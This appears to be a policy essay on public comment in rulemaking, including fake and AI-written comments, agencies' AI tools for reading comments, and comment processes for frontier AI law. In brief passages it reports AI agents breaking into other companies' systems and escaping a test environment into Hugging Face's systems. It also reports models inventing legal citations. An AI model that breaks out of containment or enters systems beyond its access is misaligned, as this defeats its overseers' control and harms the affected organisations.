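An agency can also issue a rule without first inviting public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this for "good cause", when the agency finds that notice would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts have traditionally read this exception narrowly, as meant for emergencies and trivial corrections. Some agencies ask for comments after publishing the rule, but by then they have less reason to listen. The GAO audit that counted rules issued without a proposal found that agencies had invited comments on 77 major ones but never responded to the comments on 26 of them.

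In his memorandum of April 9, 2025, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, President Trump tried to use the good-cause exemption on a much larger scale. He told agencies to look for rules that conflicted with any of ten Supreme Court decisions and to repeal clearly unlawful ones without notice where the exemption allowed. One of the ten was *Ohio v. EPA*, in which the Court froze a rule because the agency had not properly answered a comment. The reasoning for skipping notice was that comments are unnecessary when the law requires a repeal, because they cannot change the result.

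The argument works if a court has struck down the rule itself or one just like it. It is much weaker when only the agency has concluded that a ruling about something else makes its rule unlawful, since people would often want to comment on that conclusion.

Earlier rulings do not favor the memorandum. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the 2015 case on the duty to respond, the Supreme Court also said that agencies must use the same procedure to repeal a rule as they used to make it. In 2009 a federal judge refused the government's request to cancel one of its own mining rules, because granting it would have let officials avoid the normal steps for repeal.

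In November 2025 an appeals court put on hold an emergency FMCSA rule restricting commercial driving licences for some foreign drivers. Two unions were among the challengers, and their objections included the lack of a comment period. The case did not test the memorandum's reasoning, because FMCSA had argued that the danger was urgent, not that an older rule was unlawful.

Agencies can often find an exemption from the requirement to take public comments. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for recipients of federal funds without taking comments first. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about grants, so civil rights groups had no proposal to comment on.

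### An agreement made over lunch

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). They also said they would work to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

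The one-page accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". He published it on social media, so the public record is only the finished text, with no draft, comments or explanation of the choices in it.

The signing followed a closed-door lunch at the White House, The Straits Times reported, and the executives at the meeting included Brockman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. House Speaker Mike Johnson joined them when they spoke to reporters. Neither report names a union, a safety group or an independent researcher among the participants. Someone from outside may have advised on the text, but the public has no way to check.

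For a rule, a reader could compare the draft with the final text and see, for example, whether companies had argued against publishing audit results. Here, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House asked for more than it got, or whether a company asked for stricter terms and did not get them.

The government has since started to fill in the details. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that companies must hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If an agency did so by rule, it would normally have to publish a proposal, but unions and safety groups would be commenting on terms the companies had already accepted.

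The accord at least lets outsiders read what the companies promised, but an earlier arrangement was more secretive. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a September 9 letter urging Trump to release the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems that supported a June 2 executive order. The letter described a confidential process that would give the government priority access to frontier systems.

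Congress has no docket either, and lobbyists routinely give legislators draft bills in private. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Critics could object only because someone had leaked the text. A lobbying disclosure would have shown that Anthropic was working on AI legislation, but not the terms it wanted.

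### When does contact become capture?

There is a good case for private contact, because officials cannot write sensible rules for systems they don't understand, and developers know things nobody else does. A company may tell an official in a meeting that its safety test is unreliable, but it is unlikely to put that in a file its competitors and their lawyers can read. Yackee warns against treating private influence as sinister in itself, and notes that requiring a record of every early conversation could make it harder for agencies to get the information they need. In the survey, people who had private contacts were also more likely to have given officials data and studies.

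Hiring former officials may help less than people assume. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) compared the wording of comments with final rules from 2000 to 2016 and found no link between these "revolving door" connections and lobbying success. The comparison covers only comments and final rules, so it would not detect a former official who got a company's view into the proposal before anyone commented.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a demanding standard for claims of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book he edited with David Moss. Anyone making the claim must first say what the public interest required, in a form that others could dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to be a believable cause of it. Wei and colleagues adapted their definition partly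 from Carpenter's work, and stress that industry influence is not capture if it leads to good policy.

By this standard, the accord is not a proven case of capture. The companies took part and its light demands suit them, but people disagree about what the public interest requires. Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. The second step is harder because nobody has published an earlier version to compare with the final text. The White House may have wanted strict audits and given way, or it may never have wanted more than a page. The people involved also described the result differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

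## Do fake comments and AI tools make the record unreliable?

The number of comments on each side was never good evidence of public opinion, and fabricated and AI-written comments make it even weaker. The comments are still a fairly good record of arguments, because an objection to a cost estimate can be sound no matter who wrote it. The AI tools that agencies use to read comments are a newer problem, since they may affect which arguments officials see.

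### The 2017 net neutrality comments

In 2017 the FCC repealed rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general's office counted more than 22 million comments in the proceeding and found that nearly 18 million were fake, Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Spangher's team puts the total number of comments closer to 25 million.

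Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T, Charter and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign for the repeal. It hired marketing firms called lead generators, which collected people's details by offering gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of these firms "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the report, quoted by Common Dreams (2021). They produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for about 50 cents each. The comments used real people's names and personal information without their consent, according to Law & Crime.

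The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that three more firms settled for $615,000 that year.

About half of the fake comments supported net neutrality and about half opposed it, according to IT World Canada's *Three firms fined for fabricating comments on net neutrality*. Since about four fifths of all the comments were fake, a tally of the two sides would mostly have measured which side fabricated more.

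The attorney general's report said many of the comments gave the FCC "cover" for the repeal, but that doesn't show they caused it. The FCC had proposed the repeal before anyone commented. The FCC cited individual comments by number, which is unusual, yet an earlier study recovered only about 1,200 links between comments and the FCC's answers, according to Spangher and colleagues. So the FCC responded to only a tiny part of the file in its written reasons. We can't tell from those reasons whether millions of apparent supporters made the repeal politically easier, as real supporters seem to have done for the "Do Not Call" rule.

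Farrell and Schneier wrote in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators caught the scheme because it was fairly crude. They warned that AI could produce comments that seem genuine on the same scale.

### Gas appliances in Southern California

The best-documented recent case comes from the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered fees on new gas appliances, starting at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, while its agenda items usually attract a handful.

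Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who paid for it.

The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The district's cybersecurity staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. People whose names were used without permission may also have been more likely to reply.

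CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people. If so, the campaign could plausibly have reached 20,000, since only one in 25 had to agree. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. The company advertises a tool that helps people write individual letters instead of signing a form letter, and someone who reads and approves such a letter hasn't faked anything.

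The board rejected the proposal 7–5. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that the board then voted 7–4 to consider less strict options, with members citing costs and strain on the electricity grid. Agency insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. That is plausible, because the proposal would have passed if two members had switched sides. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalties on gas appliances, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to Klink. About 250 people, some on each side, also joined the meeting. Any of these could have swayed two members against the proposal.

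The volume of comments probably matters more to a board like this than to a federal agency. The board's members are elected and appointed politicians who can vote no because their constituents seem angry, whereas a federal agency has to defend its decision with reasons.

Similar complaints have followed elsewhere:

- In February 2026 advocates asked California prosecutors to investigate the Los Angeles campaign, and CleanTechnica (2026) reported that CiviClick faced similar allegations over gas infrastructure in North Carolina.
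- Chevron gave $150,000 to a Bay Area group accused of using AI to fight rules that would phase out gas water heaters, according to Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*. The group claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay, but its claim is not evidence that the comments caused it.
- Ohio officials have received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). As the 2017 case shows, fakes don't require AI.

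These are all disputes about energy, mostly before state and local bodies, and not about AI policy.

Language models could also improve participation. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts? The role of large language models in public commenting*, point out that the models might let ordinary people understand a dense proposal and write an effective comment. They add that the groups that already comment most may be best placed to use the models.

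### How agencies sort the comments

Federal agencies have no consistent or central policy for screening comments, according to Corcoran (2023), but they commonly use software to find duplicates. One method, MinHash, catches ordinary form letters by breaking each comment into short overlapping strings of text and estimating how many of them two comments share. In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) removed 6,923 near-duplicates from 9,438 comments in two federal dockets from 2025.

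Detecting duplicates by shared text fails when software rewrites each letter. "This rule will raise my heating bill" and "My family can't afford what you are adding to our gas costs" make the same complaint but share almost no text. Spangher and colleagues used one such method, MinHash, to build DOCKET, and acknowledge that it fails when language models rewrite comments. Their counts therefore probably overstate the number of independent commenters, even after duplicates are removed.

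At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. Kim and colleagues name tools at agencies including the Interior Department and the Centers for Disease Control. The Justice Department's Docketscope looks for duplicate and computer-generated submissions, groups comments by topic and picks out the substantive arguments the agency must consider. The Energy Department's PermitAI extracts points from comments on environmental reviews.

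Former federal officials warned that courts might overturn agency actions that relied on AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). If an AI summary of comments leaves out a significant objection, the agency won't answer it. In *Ohio v. EPA*, one disputed comment was enough for the Supreme Court to pause a national plan.

### Do summaries treat commenters equally?

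Kim's team tested this with 182 real comments on proposals from the Interior Department and EPA. They removed details that identified the writer, then added a name and one of two occupations, financial analyst or street vendor. Eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta produced more than 106,000 summaries of the different versions.

All eight models summarised a comment less faithfully when it was attributed to a street vendor, though the average difference was small, at about 1 percent less similarity in meaning. These summaries also used simpler language, by about 0.7 of a school grade. Names associated with different races and genders made no consistent difference, and spelling and grammar mistakes made almost none.

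A few summaries can fail badly even when the average difference is small. One model summarised an EPA comment in detail when it carried no name or occupation, but wrote "No further substantive feedback was provided" when the same text was attributed to a street vendor. An official who relied on that second summary would have had no reason to read the comment.

The researchers gave the models a one-sentence instruction and could not test the systems that agencies use, which may do better or worse. They measured similarity with software instead of human readers. They tested only two occupations, so the results don't show how a truck driver or a train conductor would fare. This gap matters because workers often have to mention their jobs to explain how they know something.

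### How people react to AI screening

AI screening doesn't seem to put people off much, though the evidence is limited. In *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E‐Rulemaking*, Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments based on a real proposal about gun dealers. In the first, 149 people read a set of comments that were all different or a set that included many duplicates. In the second, 250 people also read that the agency screened comments using staff, AI or both.

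The screening method made no significant difference to people's trust in the agency, their view of the rule's legitimacy or their intention to comment. Seeing duplicate comments didn't make them less willing to comment either. Their involvement in the gun issue mattered far more. In the second experiment, the most involved group rated its trust in the agency at 3.92 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for the least involved group.

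The second experiment split 250 people across 18 combinations of conditions and levels of involvement, or about 14 in each, so it could easily have missed modest effects. Participants also read a short paragraph about how an agency handled other people's comments. Someone who learned that software had thrown out their own comment might be much less accepting of it.

Jensen, one of the researchers, notes in the slides *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the use of AI in this process had not been through legal review.

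### Can a model predict what commenters will say?

An agency could go further and ask a model what objections the public would raise. Spangher and colleagues tested this on 558 proceedings from DOCKET, all of which had drawn comments on particular provisions. They gave each model the proposed provisions and asked it to predict the commenters' claims.

To score a claim, software found up to three of the most similar claims by real commenters on the same proposal. Another language model then labelled each pair as the same, related, opposing or different, and only "same" counted as a match. Between 18 and 30 percent of the models' claims matched one made by a real person or organisation.

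More than half of the models' claims were new points about topics that commenters had raised, and some of those points may have been useful. The score measures how closely a model resembles the people who commented, not the quality of its advice.

The models differed from people in consistent ways. About 60 percent of GPT-5 mini's claims were procedural, such as that a provision was unclear, compared with 16 percent of human claims. The model opposed a provision outright in 5 percent of its claims, compared with 30 percent for people. Arguments from experience were almost absent from the model's claims.

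The models were much better at sounding like commenters, matching real ones on 65 to 82 percent of their styles and types of argument. When the researchers told a model to ground its claims in law, 86 percent of its comments cited a statute, compared with 16 percent of real comments, but they think many of the model's citations were invented. A long list of citations is therefore a weaker sign of a serious comment than it was when a lawyer had to spend time writing it.

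### Agreement with unions

Spangher's team also calculated how often a model and a real commenter took the same side when both had made a point about the same thing. The table shows the percentages for the models without special instructions.

| Commenter | Government bodies | Industry | Unions | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 59 | 38 | 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 65 | 60 | 48 | 58 |
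| GPT-5 | 66 | 68 | 61 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 44 | 26 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 55 | 46 | 53 |
| Other human commenters | – | 77 | 67 (six pairs) | 75 |

Four of the five models agreed with unions least, while Llama 3.1 8B agreed least with expert organisations. The models covered every group's claims roughly in proportion, but they more often sided against unions. About half of the gap in agreement arises because unions write mostly about safety, where the models were less likely to agree with commenters of any kind.

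Other human commenters also agreed with unions relatively little, and the researchers draw conflicting conclusions from this. In the main text, they say the models agreed with unions even less than people did. In the appendix, they say the models were no more opposed to unions than other commenters. The conclusion in the appendix is more cautious, but neither has much support. The comparison within the same proceedings uses six pairs. The other comparison uses comments from different proceedings at the same agency, and those comments agreed with unions 14 percent of the time and with other groups 23 to 36 percent of the time.

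None of the five models is among the newest, and current models may do better, since the gap between unions and the average was smallest for GPT-5, the most capable of the five. The models also wrote claims in this test rather than summarising real ones, so the results are only indirect evidence about the tools agencies use to read comments.

### What this does to measures of influence

Suppose an agency proposes that robotaxi companies report every collision. A consultant uses a language model to send 3,000 differently worded letters against the rule, signed with names from a marketing list, and 300 taxi drivers write in support. Software that removes duplicates would keep all 3,000 letters. If the agency weakened the rule, a study that matched comments to changes would record thousands of successes for individuals, even though the change was a success for one client. If the agency ignored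 the letters, the same study would make individuals look powerless.

Judge-Lord's method of grouping commenters into coalitions handles this better, because the 3,000 letters would count as one side's campaign. But it works only if the person coding the comments can tell who organised them. That was easy for the train crew rule, because the letters were openly form letters from unions and other groups.

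Fake comments do less damage to arguments that an agency can check than to testimony, whose value depends on the witness. An error in a cost estimate is still an error if a fictitious person points it out, but an invented account of a near miss is worthless. The courts that considered the train crew rule took workers' accounts seriously, and many invented accounts in the record would give officials a reason to discount the real ones. This would hurt unions and individuals more than companies, which rely less on personal experience.

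If agency staff work from automated summaries, they may never see a union's argument. When the preamble then ignores it, readers will normally assume that officials thought it didn't need an answer. If the rule is binding, the union can find its original comment in the docket and challenge the omission in court. But most of the AI proceedings only requested information, and in those a comment that the software dropped would look the same as one that officials had read and set aside.

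## How should comment processes for frontier AI be designed?

Agencies that write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, should publish their drafts, explain what they did with commenters' main requests, and let independent reviewers check company evidence that the public can't see. New York's ordinary rulemaking procedure already covers drafts and explanations, but only when the state writes a formal rule. Confidential evidence is harder to handle, and nobody has a well-tested way to do it in a comment process.

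### What frontier AI changes

Almost nobody outside an AI developer can describe how its unreleased models behave, whereas thousands of workers in the train crew dispute could describe what a conductor does. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, says in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) that much of what regulators and the public know comes from voluntary company disclosures, or from employees who speak out and sometimes lose their careers for it. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke out of an internal test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Snyder, the outside researchers who investigated had limited access to company information and only a few days to work.

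Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen would be dangerous. But secrecy also means that a union or safety group may have to comment on a rule without seeing the incidents that prompted it.

Laws on frontier models also become outdated quickly. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and replaced the text in March 2026. Two legislators introduced an expanded version in October, before the first had taken effect. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for requiring reports instead of fixing technical limits, but it doesn't remove the need for comments. People can disagree just as much about what a company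 must report, as the dispute over robotaxi crashes showed.

### The processes now open or due

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

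Outsiders have considerable rights when a New York agency makes rules. The state's general rulemaking law, *Rule making procedure* (New York State Senate, 2020), normally requires the agency to take comments for at least 60 days. The agency must then publish an assessment that summarises the issues, gives reasons for rejecting significant alternatives and describes any changes it made because of comments. If it substantially revises the proposal, it must take comments for another 45 days. The federal statute is much vaguer, and most of the duty to respond to comments comes from court decisions.

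But the office may be able to do a lot without a rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorises rules only "as needed". The office decides what developers must put in their registration statements, and it can agree with each developer on a schedule for reporting the risks of models used internally. Neither step clearly requires a comment period. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November. The office does not appear to have proposed any regulations by early December. Under the Act, it must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

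The same department consulted more widely on a law about "buy now, pay later" loans. It asked for information in July 2025, two months after the law passed, and published a draft the following February. The draft was open for comment from February 23 to March 5, according to PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations*. The formal proposal followed on July 15, 2026, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* (2026). People therefore had two chances to comment before the formal comment period, but the proposal came 14 months after the law passed. The office has less reason to consult anyone on the RAISE Act because, unlike the lending law, it can take effect without regulations.

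California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives outsiders a weaker role. Each year the state's Department of Technology must advise legislators on whether to update the law's definitions, taking account of input from academics, industry and others, but it doesn't have to respond to that input.

Illinois relies on annual independent audits, which start in 2028. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, a developer must publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The public does not take part in the audits.

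All three states may let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard, so the choice of standard could matter more than any other rule. Dharia and Borgia (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* that Illinois would accept only a federal standard with audits at least as rigorous as its own. In New York, the office would have to choose the standard by regulation, which should give outsiders a chance to object to a weak standard.

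The federal government has the least open process. Under the 2026 White House accord, minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. The accord is voluntary, so no law requires officials to publish a draft. They announced the deadline on December 3, so even a 30-day comment period would take up half the available time.

| Process | Can outsiders comment? | Must anyone answer? |
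|---|---|---|
| New York: formal rules | Yes, usually for at least 60 days | Yes, in a published assessment |
| New York: registration forms and reporting schedules | Only if the office invites them | No |
| California: yearly advice on definitions | Yes, the state must consider input | No |
| Illinois: company audits | No, but they can read a redacted report | No |
| Federal: standards for internal controls | Only if officials invite them | No |

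### How Europe wrote its code of practice

The European Union tried something between a formal rulemaking and a private negotiation. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for providers whose models pose "systemic risk". A code of practice sets out ways to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to companies either way.

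The European Commission's AI Office invited anyone with a relevant interest to register to help draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and nearly 1,000 participants did. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. Participants had only two weeks to respond to the first draft. The final code appeared on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late.

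| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Number of commitments | 18 in the third draft | 12 |
| Risks that companies must always assess | The first draft's list included large-scale discrimination | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Copyright in data that others collected | The third draft asked developers to seek information about it | No such measure |

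The change to the list of risks drew the sharpest criticism. The third draft moved discrimination and several other risks to a list that companies could choose to consider, and some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission. The final code requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks, but it doesn't specifically require them to always assess discrimination.

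Two civil society groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, also argued in April 2025 that model developers had a structural advantage, including their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had little chance to speak in large online meetings. This unequal access is partly due to the Act, which provides for developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics may "support the process".

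Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Google signed but warned that the code might slow down approvals and expose trade secrets. Authors' and publishers' groups thought the copyright chapter was too weak.

Complaints from every side don't show that the result was balanced, because a process can favour one side and still disappoint it. The drafts are better evidence. They show that the measure on other people's data was removed between March and July 2025, after developers had criticised the copyright chapter. The removal suited developers, but outsiders can't tell whether they caused it, because there was no public file of everyone's comments on each draft and the chairs did not have to explain each change.

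Europe's process still had one clear advantage over AV STEP, NHTSA's withdrawn programme for automated cars. Companies could have avoided AV STEP's duties by staying out, but Meta was still bound by the law when it refused the code, so its refusal did not end the project. An American agency that wants companies to help write voluntary standards would have a stronger bargaining position if companies that refused still faced a binding duty.

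### Which views reached the AI Act

In 2020, the European Commission held a consultation on a white paper that set out its early plans for the AI Act. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) analysed 326 of the 440 position papers submitted. Software matched their sentences against a list of phrases for themes such as innovation, fundamental rights and regulatory design. Lake then grouped the papers by the themes they stressed and compared each group with the white paper and the final Act.

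The six groups did not divide neatly into industry and civil society. In the group that stressed rights, for example, non-governmental organisations wrote 43.5 percent of the papers, and businesses and academics each wrote about 14.5 percent. Papers about oversight and regulatory design lost the least similarity between the white paper and the Act, those that stressed innovation or the burden on industry lost the most, and the rights group was in between. Lake concludes that requests survive, whoever makes them, when officials can turn them into enforceable duties.

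That is plausible, but the method makes the result almost inevitable. A white paper discusses aims, while a statute assigns duties to named authorities, so any statute would look more like a paper about oversight than one about Europe's place in the world economy, even if nobody in the Commission had read either paper. Like the topic modelling of comments on the AI Action Plan, the software can't identify which side a commenter is on.

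Lake acknowledges that the analysis shows correspondence, not influence. Lake also claims that the pattern was already present in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but compared only the white paper and the final Act. The analysis therefore doesn't show that industry lost, but it gives commenters reason to write their concerns as duties, and agencies reason to help those who can't. For example, "an employer must let a rejected applicant speak to a person" is much easier to turn into a provision than "AI must respect human dignity."

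### Canada's summary without numbers

In 2025, Canada held a 30-day public consultation on its AI strategy and received more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 participants, 83 percent of them individuals. The government used several language models to sort the answers into themes, with people checking at various stages. Its summary, published in February 2026, reported that participants "strongly emphasized" attracting talent and that others worried about jobs, privacy and the environment. It did not include the number of people who held each view.

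*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, an article by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, counted keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and about harms in 34.6 percent. The counts are rough, because an entry saying that "ethical AI will make Canada rich" would fall under both headings, and the article gives 32 percent for ethical harms in another passage. The figures don't show that Canadians were evenly divided, especially since participants chose to take part.

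BetaKit could do this only because the government had published the full data file. Publishing it took little effort and let outsiders check the government's summary, which matters more when software reads the comments first. The government did not publish the prompts it gave the models or say how it had decided that they sorted at least 90 percent of answers correctly. The minister's office declined to explain how it had weighted the responses. An agency that uses AI to sort comments should publish all of this information.

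From the start, human rights groups objected to the consultation's short deadline and to what they saw as an industry slant in the government's expert task force. Their open letter led to a rival public consultation.

### Accounting for each request

The simplest reform is a public table of the main requests, showing who made each one, what the agency did and why. New York's assessment of comments comes close, but the law doesn't require it to name the people who made the requests. Names would let readers see whether developers, unions or safety groups were getting the changes they requested. Aaronson and Moreno compared three countries' AI consultations and found that Australia did something similar without a legal duty.

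The table should also record what officials planned before the comments arrived, so that readers can spot concessions the agency had always meant to make. Officials might fill in that column dishonestly, or keep early drafts vague so there is nothing to record. Publishing several dated drafts, as the EU did, would make this harder.

The work would be substantial but not enormous. Suppose an agency receives 332 comments, the number NTIA counted on open-weight models, with five requests in each. At 20 minutes per request, the table would take about 550 hours, or 14 weeks for one person. That is a lot for New York's AI oversight office, whose first full-time hire the governor announced only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Newsday). A company could also split one objection into forty to tie up the staff, so the agency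 should group requests for the same thing.

### Answering requests for information

Congress could require agencies to answer the comments they receive on requests for information. The strongest version would let commenters sue if the agency overlooked a significant point, as they can with a binding rule.

I think letting commenters sue over reports that bind nobody would be a mistake. It would mostly help organisations that already have lawyers, and agencies would probably respond by asking fewer public questions and holding more private meetings. A lighter duty, with no role for the courts, would avoid most of this. Within, say, 90 days, the agency would publish the comments, count who sent them, list the main requests, and state which it intended to pursue and why. An agency could still give empty reasons, but it would have to put them in writing, which NTIA largely avoided.

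### Finding and paying the missing participants

A table of requests does not help people who never sent one. *Representative Rulemaking* (Rossi and Stack, 2023) proposes that agencies begin by naming the groups they expect to hear from, then report in the final rule whether those groups took part. For a rule on incident reports, New York might name developers, their employees, cybersecurity firms, hospitals and emergency workers' unions. If no hospital commented, officials could call a few before finishing the rule.

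Writing the list is easy, but deciding who belongs on it is difficult when a catastrophe could affect everyone. An agency could also name only groups it knows will agree with it. Rossi and Stack want courts to help hold agencies to the list, but a developer that disliked a rule could then challenge it on the grounds that a union had not taken part. An executive order that gave nobody a right to sue would avoid this, though agencies could more easily ignore the order.

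Rossi and Stack propose that the agency hold a contest to choose an organisation to represent less powerful groups when those groups are unlikely to take part. The organisation would need money for engineers and lawyers. The RAISE Act already charges large developers for the cost of running the new office, and legislators could add the cost of a fund for participants to those charges.

One objection to funding groups to comment is that officials would be choosing their own critics. A group that hoped for money next year might soften its comments this year, and developers would resent paying for their opponents. California's utilities commission partly addresses this by paying groups afterwards if they made a "substantial contribution" to a decision. That rewards useful work over good connections, but a small charity has to find the money first and may never get it back. For frontier AI, a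 modest advance grant from a body separate from the regulator seems better, even though some of the money would go to comments that changed nothing.

### Checking what companies claim

If a developer claims that a proposed safety test would delay each model by six months, the agency could refuse to rely on the claim unless the developer discloses the data and method behind it. The same rule should apply to all commenters, since advocacy groups also make unsupported claims. But it would burden workers who can't document an incident without identifying themselves, so the agency should still accept first-hand accounts and weigh them as such.

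Developers would object that the data contain trade secrets or information useful to attackers. The RAISE Act lets developers redact such details from the safety documents they must publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as safety allows and keep the full version for five years. This rule is workable, and an agency could copy it for comments. The Act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. On its face, that could cover a comment letter, though it wouldn't cover a company that left out an unfavorable result.

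Companies might respond by making the same claims in meetings instead, so the rule would also have to cover private contacts. Otherwise, it would make the most important evidence even harder to see.

An agency can let a few outsiders read secret evidence under strict conditions. The Federal Communications Commission does this in some merger reviews, where the other side's lawyers and experts sign a protective order before they see confidential filings. For evidence about how to get an AI model to help with a biological weapon, the group would have to be smaller and the security tighter, because a leak could lead to deaths rather than a company's financial loss.

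According to StateScoop, New York's proposed expansion of the RAISE Act would require independent examiners, licensed by the state, to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. These examiners could also be asked to review confidential evidence in a rulemaking and publish a short finding, such as "the data support a delay of two months, not six". Commenters could respond to the finding, though they couldn't check the data. Snyder wants examiners with the same technical background as the companies' own researchers, but many such people will have worked for a developer or hope to. According to McDermott, the Illinois bill partly addresses this problem by requiring each audit report to describe how the auditor managed conflicts of interest.

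Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help an Illinois official check a developer's claim against incidents reported in New York. But each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

### Keeping up with the models

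These reforms take time, and delay usually favours those who want no rule. In New York a proposal lapses if the agency doesn't adopt it within a year, although a late revision can add 90 days. The comment periods for a proposal and one substantial revision take at least 105 days, not counting the time needed to read the comments. A developer that wanted a proposal to lapse would have good reason to send long technical objections that the agency would have to answer.

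Agencies can limit this by settling time-consuming questions early. Officials could use an informal draft to debate what counts as an incident, as the same New York department did with its lending rules, though ten days is too short for a volunteer group to respond. The rule could then set a stable duty and leave the details to a list that the office reopens for comment every year. The office could do this alongside the annual report that the RAISE Act requires from 2028, which must include any changes to the law that the office recommends. A drawback of annual revision is that a company with a permanent policy staff can comment every year, while a small charity may not.

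When a new danger is too urgent for the ordinary rulemaking process, New York agencies can adopt an emergency rule that takes effect at once and normally expires after 90 days unless the agency completes that process. This suits fast-moving technology better than the federal "good cause" exception, which has no such expiry date. But agencies can readopt an emergency rule for up to 60 days at a time, so an agency could keep one in force while putting off the comment period.
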